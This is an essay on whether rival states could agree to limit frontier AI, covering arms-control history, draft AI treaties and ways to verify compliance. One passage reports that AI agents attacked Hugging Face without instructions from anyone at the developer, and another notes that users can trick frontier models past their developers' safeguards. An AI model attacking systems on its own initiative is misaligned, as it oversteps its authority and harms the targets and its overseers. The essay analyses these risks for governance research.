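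Katzke and Futerman can fairly reply that the prize and the danger are connected, since a system that could defeat armies would be terrible to lose control of. But a government can agree with that and still trust its engineers to keep control. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that his administration worries about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war holds up better against such a government because it only requires the rival to be afraid, though afraid enough to attack a nuclear power.

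Greater fear wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. If both sides came to see a joint race as worse than losing, Jervis's analysis implies that they would be playing Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A state that convinced its rival it would race no matter what could then force the rival to hold back, so the more cautious government would have less bargaining power.

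Fearon doubts that two states would stay stuck in a pure stag hunt, because they could talk to each other. If he is right, a continuing race between the United States and China would suggest that at least one of them wants to win, can't trust the other's future promises, or doesn't believe in the danger. Talks may be harder when more than two developers matter. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming at human-level AI in 37 countries. Most were probably far from the frontier, but even if there were only ten serious developers, each independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten would do so is about 60%, which is below the two-thirds that the original stag hunt required.

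It isn't clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls as well as tightened them. China may be hiding its plans. But if it isn't racing yet, an American push to win could lead it to start.

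## Have rival states kept agreements on dangerous technologies before?

Rival states have kept some agreements on dangerous technologies for decades, even when this meant destroying existing weapons. They have also cheated on a huge scale. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. Few of these agreements required as much of a state as a limit on frontier AI training would.

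### Two attempts without working inspections

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up, but only once a system of international control was working. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

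The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out later. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own. Baruch's timetable would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet timetable would have ended the American lead before anyone could check for secret Soviet work. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason if the country that is behind has to accept inspectors before the country that is ahead gives anything up.

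The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making or storing germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, so the United States gave up little by joining the treaty.

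The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and developed diseases such as anthrax and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

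A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, so the programme was easy to hide. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing American secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already gives governments a legal basis for making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, but predicts that states would struggle to agree even on a clarification saying so.

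### Inspecting civilian industry

Since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have checked that members other than the five permitted nuclear powers don't divert material from civilian reactors and fuel plants. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but today nine have it. The treaty is only part of the explanation, since American protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own bombs.

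Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 members have been able to sign an extra protocol that gives inspectors wider access. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium in 1992. But nobody found a response that would stop the programme, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

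The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other states. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI from everyone else than on restraining themselves, as some developing countries already suspect.

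The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Its inspectors watched members destroy their stockpiles and still visit civilian factories that handle chemicals with military uses. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none ever has. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

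Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared stockpile and went on using chemical weapons, according to the convention's own investigators. The treaty also had favourable conditions. Gas is of limited use against soldiers with protective equipment, and the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, before the treaty existed. Chemical companies helped design the inspections. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so joining helps a country's chemical trade.

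### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

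The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements without much trust. In September 1987, President Ronald Reagan's advisers brought him a list of unsettled points, with how to check compliance at the top. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, thinks such doubts probably helped. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement, but if political change in the rival country makes it less sure, a deal with intrusive inspections may be worth the risk. If she is right, Washington and Beijing wouldn't need to trust each other before signing an AI agreement, but each would have to think the other might keep it.

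The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. Washington publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, while Russia denied any violation. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF case fits that complaint fairly well, but the treaty had kept the missiles it banned out of Europe for about two decades. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that verified agreements like the INF treaty probably stopped the nuclear arms race from getting worse.

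START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range weapons under the treaty's counting rules and allowed a dozen kinds of inspection. Both sides met the limits by the 2001 deadline. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and set lower limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged data about their forces.

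Inspections under the treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2021 President Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating over weapons the treaty didn't cover, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in 2023 but said Russia would respect its limits.

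### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If that deal existed, it led to no further agreement. In October, *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, said that Moscow and Washington had no treaty limits, no informal understandings and no talks on replacing them. A few Cold War agreements survive, including one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but they don't limit anyone's arsenal.

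Putin had offered to keep the main limits for another year if Washington did the same. Kommersant reported that the United States wasn't interested because it didn't want to restrict itself while China was building up. Washington wants China in any new agreement, and Moscow wants the British and French arsenals to count, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, a Vietnamese report based on Russian state media. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 October, Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi if the three met at the Shenzhen summit.

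The end of New START also ended the duty to exchange data and accept inspections, so it is now harder to know whether either side has exceeded the old limits, though the treaty's end doesn't prove that either has. New START was designed for a world with two large nuclear arsenals, and the growth of a third made one party unwilling to continue. That is a warning for a two-country AI deal, because AI could produce a third power much faster than nuclear weapons did.

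### The ozone layer

The most successful agreement on a dangerous technology is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. These chemicals include CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Governments report their own production, while scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists found from these measurements that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

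Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99%. The protocol bans trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. A fund pays poorer countries to switch. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could earn money selling the replacements.

The science also made the choice easy for the United States, the biggest producer. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost $21 billion and bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. Unlike a state in the stag hunt, the United States stood to gain by acting alone. A government that thinks AI restraint would hand victory to its rival does not expect such a gain.

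### How rare arms control is

These treaties are famous partly because there are so few like them. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war". That is fewer than one a year, even though the count includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side often expose the other's military secrets. They find the rarity of such agreements puzzling because militaries took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, or $2.7 trillion, and rivals who both cut back could in principle keep the same balance of power for less money. They built a mathematical model of a state that might arm and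 a rival that might monitor it, then tested it against the record of negotiations in three settings: Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

The period between the world wars gives the clearest comparison, because the same governments tried to limit several kinds of weapon at once. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The treaties needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies and journalists could watch the work. The same powers failed to limit aircraft or armies, because a factory that made airliners could soon be making bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. So they spent less on large warships and kept arming in other ways.

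Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much the cases matter, but it doesn't measure what share of all failures their theory explains. They also chose the settings for their variety, so we can't infer from the study how often the problem occurs elsewhere. AI is hard to place in the comparison because the largest data centres are as conspicuous as battleships, but their chips are as easy to switch from civilian to military work as an aircraft factory.

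### What the evaluations found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, drawn from a search of about 24,000 records. It combines the results of the 82 better-quality studies to compare six policy areas. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect on average.

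The team also compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They conclude that a future treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The researchers had announced the comparison by enforcement in advance in their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so the result probably didn't come from trying many comparisons.

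The review is discouraging for an AI treaty, but less so than its title suggests. It leaves out treaties between only two countries, such as the INF Treaty and New START. To compare very different outcomes, it converts them into a score that measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how much good the treaty did. Countries may also put penalties only into treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look effective even if the countries would have complied without them.

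The finding on transparency fits the North Korean case, in which detection alone achieved little. Inspections still have a purpose, since penalties depend on detection.

Treaties seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because large groups water down the text to reach consensus. This favours starting with the United States and China rather than the whole UN, although the researchers call the pattern only suggestive. They also found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. Negotiation itself may change how governments behave, or governments may sign after they have already decided to change.

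### What compliance proves

Most states keep most of their treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that this suggests states generally want to keep their promises. They blame most violations on vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, and the time it takes to make the changes a treaty requires. To improve compliance, they usually favor discussion and practical help over sanctions.

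George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They thought states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A state that plans to build 900 missiles and signs a limit of 1,000 will comply perfectly without changing its plans. A treaty that requires a bigger change gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger penalty.

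New START gives some support to the view that states agree to limits they already meet. When it took effect, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, both already below the treaty's main limits. States may also sign because a treaty helps them compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that Nixon's government wanted the 1972 treaty on missile defences to bring the United States an advantage as well as stability and disarmament. But a limit above a state's current forces can still stop it from building past that limit later, and New START's inspections gave Washington information it would otherwise have lacked.

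Each side of the debate can explain some violations. In the 1990s Russia missed its deadline for ending CFC production because it was short of money, and foreign governments paid to close the factories, as Chayes and Chayes would have recommended. But practical help would not have ended Biopreparat, which didn't result from a misunderstanding or a shortage of staff.

An AI treaty would probably face both kinds of violation. Two governments might honestly disagree about how to count the computation in a training run, and experts could settle that. A secret project aimed at a decisive lead would be much more like Biopreparat. A limit on frontier training would also require large changes from companies and governments that are spending heavily to expand it, so Downs and his colleagues are the better guide to how much enforcement it would need. The INF Treaty is some evidence that deep cuts are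 possible, but it had frequent inspections and a Soviet leadership that badly wanted to spend less on weapons.

### How AI compares

Five features recur in the successes, though no treaty had all of them. AI most resembles those cases in its small number of producers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the supply chain for AI chips narrow enough to monitor, much as nuclear inspectors concentrate on the few plants that can make bomb fuel. They are less confident about finding secret data centres. If a treaty banned large training runs, a state could evade it by spreading the work over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. A state that hid one trained model could also copy it as often as it liked, which it could not do with a hidden warhead.

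The biggest difference between AI and weapons is commercial value. No country's economy depended on nerve gas, but governments expect AI to bring enormous wealth. CFCs were valuable too, but refrigerators could work without them. Smaller or more specialised AI models could replace frontier systems for some jobs, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wants the most capable system.

A shared fear could still help rival states overcome many obstacles to agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led rival powers to cooperate fairly quickly. But after the Cuban crisis, the superpowers took ten years to agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles. American and Chinese officials both fear terrorists using AI, but it isn't clear that they both fear losing control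 of it, the danger that would most justify limiting their own AI training.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, for bomb fuel | No | Few large stockpiles, many chemical plants | Yes | Yes for advanced chips; less so for models |
| Visible facilities | Mostly, though Iraq hid some | No | Partly | Partly, and emissions show up in the air | Large data centres, yes; scattered chips and copied models, no |
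| Low commercial value | Yes for bombs, no for reactors | Yes for weapons, no for biotechnology | Yes for weapons, no for industrial chemicals | No | No |
| Cheap substitutes | For allies under American protection | Yes, other weapons | Yes, other weapons | Yes, within a few years | For some uses, but not for the most capable systems |
| Shared view of the danger | Yes, especially after 1962 | Partly; Moscow still wanted the weapons | Mostly | Yes, by the late 1980s | For misuse, largely; for loss of control, not yet |

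## What would a treaty have to prohibit, and whom would it bind?

Campaigners and researchers, rather than governments, have written the detailed drafts of a treaty on frontier AI. The fullest, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles. Its four authors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

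*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a much shorter draft from two years earlier. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closely related to the MIRI text and would put a new international agency in charge. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

The fourth proposal, Plan A, is a scenario rather than a legal text. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the US and Chinese governments might delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a recommendation, not a prediction, when they announced it in July 2026.

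| Proposal | What it forbids | Who governs it | How the limits change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | New training above 10²⁴ operations; research that makes general AI stronger or cheaper to train | The United States and China, each with a veto | A technical body proposes changes; either country can block them |
| Compute cap (Miotti) | Building, owning or using systems above 10²⁴ operations; human-level AI | All members, then an agency they have yet to negotiate | Yearly review; the agency may lift the ban |
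| Agency draft (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | The same training as the MIRI draft | A council of 15 states | Usually a majority vote |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | New models for a time, then any AI beyond the level of top human experts | The United States and China, then a consortium of most countries | Limits ease from 2040 if the technology is safe |

### Training above a threshold

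The MIRI draft bans superintelligence outright, defining it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Waiting to see whether a system met that definition would be too dangerous, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose forbids any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, who check that the developer is using only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² need no approval. A stricter limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Developers have already released many of these models to the public. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't take them back, but think governments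 could prevent large improvements to them.

These limits are low. The EU's AI Act requires notification only when training a model has used ten times as much compute as the MIRI draft would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the limit. The MIRI draft would let people keep using them, but Miotti's treaty also bans possession and use, so governments that adopted it today as written would have to outlaw dozens of existing products.

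Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. An inspector can estimate how many operations the training used from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The treaty's definition of an operation also matters. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, so a company that trained its model with less precise 8-bit numbers might claim to have performed none. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations.

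The draft also gives states 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely to run existing models. A hidden cluster just below the limit would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

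### Why the MIRI draft also restricts research

A fixed threshold goes out of date because developers learn to do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, sixteen H100s could do in nine days what takes them two years today.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, and Miotti proposes a yearly conference in Geneva partly to do this. But to hold capability steady for five years, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²¹, which sixteen H100s could perform in three days. If they kept going, the rule would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

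The draft would therefore restrict the research that makes the threshold obsolete. It covers better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban, including by preventing people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal.

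This would be a heavy burden on science. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The line between general and specific research is also hard to draw, because a method that halves the cost of training a medical model might well halve the cost of training a chatbot.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a limit last. They cite as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to perform certain dangerous DNA experiments. Those biologists could still work in most of their field, but many AI researchers would have to give up their main goal.

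Plan A does almost the opposite and makes all AI research public. The attraction, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would also make it harder for one company or country to build a secret lead. But it would give every efficiency improvement to anyone running a hidden data centre, which the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. Plan A therefore depends more on finding hidden chips.

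### Limits on capabilities and uses

Plan A limits AI capability directly. In the timeline from a Japanese news report, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause new models while people keep using existing ones. From 2030 to 2035, AI spreads through the economy but stays at or below the level of top human experts. Governments keep that ceiling until 2039 while researchers work out how to train honest AI and check that it is safe.

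A capability ceiling doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve. But developers can't be sure they have stayed below it until they test the finished model, and by then they may already have built one that exceeds it.

Governments give up least when they ban only certain uses of AI, since they keep the technology. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Such a promise would help with misuse and war, but it would do little about loss of control, because AI agents can attack without being told to. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions from anyone at the company.

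The MIRI draft has a similar gap, because it stops new training but lets people run existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once running a model is itself dangerous, a treaty must also control its use, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face came less than a year later, and the models involved would have counted as existing ones under any treaty signed after the attack.

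### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

States might also build the rules into the AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The parties would agree on the text, and each would train its agents to interpret it and refuse orders it forbids. The treaty might forbid agents to help with a coup, break into another country's critical networks or carry out AI research too fast for people to control.

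The idea addresses the weakness in the promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima, because an agent built to refuse any decision about using nuclear weapons would still refuse when its government was losing a war. No military would welcome inspectors watching everything its government does with its agents, and the idea might also reduce the need for that.

Treaties are often vague, so AI agents would need a method for interpreting them. *Treaty-Following AI* considers the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and special rules backed by a tribunal. It also argues that international law should treat an agent's acts as acts of the state that deployed it, so that a government couldn't blame its software for a breach.

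The other side would still have to know that a government was using the obedient agent and had no unrestricted copy elsewhere, and checking this could be as intrusive as the monitoring the agent was supposed to replace. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues point out that users can fairly easily trick today's frontier models into doing things their developers tried to prevent, and a government would have far more access to its own model than an ordinary user. The article also leaves out agents that private companies deploy. For now the proposal seems more useful as an addition to a treaty, for instance to prevent accidental breaches, than as a way to bind a government that has decided to cheat.

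### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If China paused too but nobody else did, another developer might reach the frontier in a couple of years. A treaty that bound only those two countries would therefore provide only a temporary delay.

One proposal is to start with two countries and put those that stay out at a disadvantage. Members could own large clusters and buy AI chips under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be forbidden. States that still refused to join could face sanctions. The Montreal Protocol used a similar trade rule successfully, but cheap substitutes were available for the chemicals it restricted.

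A few suppliers matter almost as much as the two main powers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands would have to cooperate. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. Beijing claims Taiwan and would probably object to a treaty that Taiwan signed as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

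Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. That would make it easy to start, but if the two states were Iceland and Fiji, for example, it would not bind any frontier company.

### Who decides, and who can block a decision

The MIRI draft gives control to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and acts by consensus. A technical body can test new models to see whether the limits still make sense. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can also amend the treaty, and its amendments bind every member. Other states may make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

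In a dispute, a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely on their own intelligence services, and one clause allows states to act alone, using force as a last resort.

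Under the agency draft, neither country could protect itself alone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The council could order an inspection by majority vote, and no member would have a veto. Baruch's plan, which also removed the veto, failed. The great powers would probably find the MIRI version easier to sign, but it would be much weaker in a dispute between them.

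The two drafts also differ over training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. One lets the developer go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days or ask for more time. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese and American inspectors could each hold up a medical model from the other country's companies indefinitely, and both countries would be tempted to do so for commercial advantage.

### How long it lasts, and what the delay costs

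The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI control problems, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong protection against misuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

Plan A has a target date, which might make it easier to accept but creates a well-known problem in game theory. If both sides know cooperation ends in 2040, then in late 2039 neither has much future cooperation to lose by cheating, and each may start preparing to race before then. Plan A reduces this problem by easing the limits only after safety checks. An open-ended treaty avoids it but encourages the long haggling that Fearon described.

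Delay could also lead to deaths if more capable AI would have produced new medicines sooner. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that unrestricted AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a treaty postponed this by ten years. The delay would result in 60 million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the treaty would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives. Kokotajlo's group puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 30%, according to ITmedia, which is well above that threshold. But someone who puts the risk at 0.5% would conclude that the treaty caused more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the danger completely. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution.

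Supporters of a treaty reply that it need not stop medical progress. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for medical AI, even above the main threshold, and people could keep using existing models. In Plan A the economy still roughly doubles every year, according to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That growth rate is part of the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how a real treaty would affect the economy. The exceptions would help less if the best medical research needed the general-purpose systems that the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI.

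### Leaving

Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Miotti keeps this rule and requires six months' notice. A government could spend those six months preparing its data centres, then start a training run the treaty forbids on the day its withdrawal took effect.

The MIRI draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving and, during that year, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This is meant to prevent the state from exploiting its freedom after it leaves. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for terms this strict. These terms might work against a small country, but if the United States or China decided to leave because it no longer trusted the other, it would be very unlikely to surrender its data centres.

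Other measures would make it physically harder to leave the treaty. Each country could install switches that let it shut down the other's clusters, or AI chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. These measures would make a country's promise to comply more credible because it would gain less by breaking it. But they would also let a rival shut down part of its economy, and a government might fear that the rival would do this during an unrelated crisis over Taiwan.

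### Is there any political will?

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt AI development. MIRI replied in its May 2026 *Summary* that many policies lack political will until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure suddenly creates it.

MIRI also describes a gradual route. The two countries would start with a joint promise about cyberattacks and other banned uses, while each tracked its own chips. They would then set up secure communication channels and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 fits the second stage, although their governments haven't made the first stage's promise about cyberattacks.

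The gradual route is more realistic than an immediate halt, but it would take longer, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay makes the problem harder. The START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, after nine years of talks a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could achieve what would have taken almost 20,000 times as much compute at the start.

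## Could a violation be detected?

Inspectors could probably detect a large training run in a data centre they knew about. A small data centre that a government kept secret would be much harder to find, and better algorithms keep increasing what a small one can do.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide verification into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, monitoring every new chip, and finding existing undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most attention had gone to declared chips, although they expect the search for undeclared ones to fail first.

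### Watching declared chips

Some of this work needs no new technology. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately. But a chip that stays in the building can still be used for forbidden work, because the same cluster might answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon.

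One remedy is compute accounting. The operator records every job its chips run, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run. To check a record, inspectors could rerun part of the job in another data centre that both governments trust. The accounts would have to be very accurate. At full speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 28 hours. That is 0.3% of a year, so accounts covering 99% of the year's chip-hours wouldn't rule out a violation.

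Engineers could also make the chips bad at training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that use it to answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest splitting a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still generate text for customers, but large-scale training would become inefficient. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

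Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six approaches, or layers, that states could combine. Most of the researchers are at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Some versions are common, but none is proven against a hostile state |
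| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Still research |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, for example from their power use | Early tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in return for protection and rewards | Could start soon, but a small, loyal team might stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but people can lie |
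| Intelligence agencies | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Already in use, but other countries may not be able to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and failed independently, at least one would expose it 87.5% of the time. But a secret data centre would have no taps or sensors, and only a few trusted people might know about it, so several layers could fail together. The study also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it doesn't show that the same methods could verify compliance with the much lower limits in MIRI's draft.

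### What power use reveals

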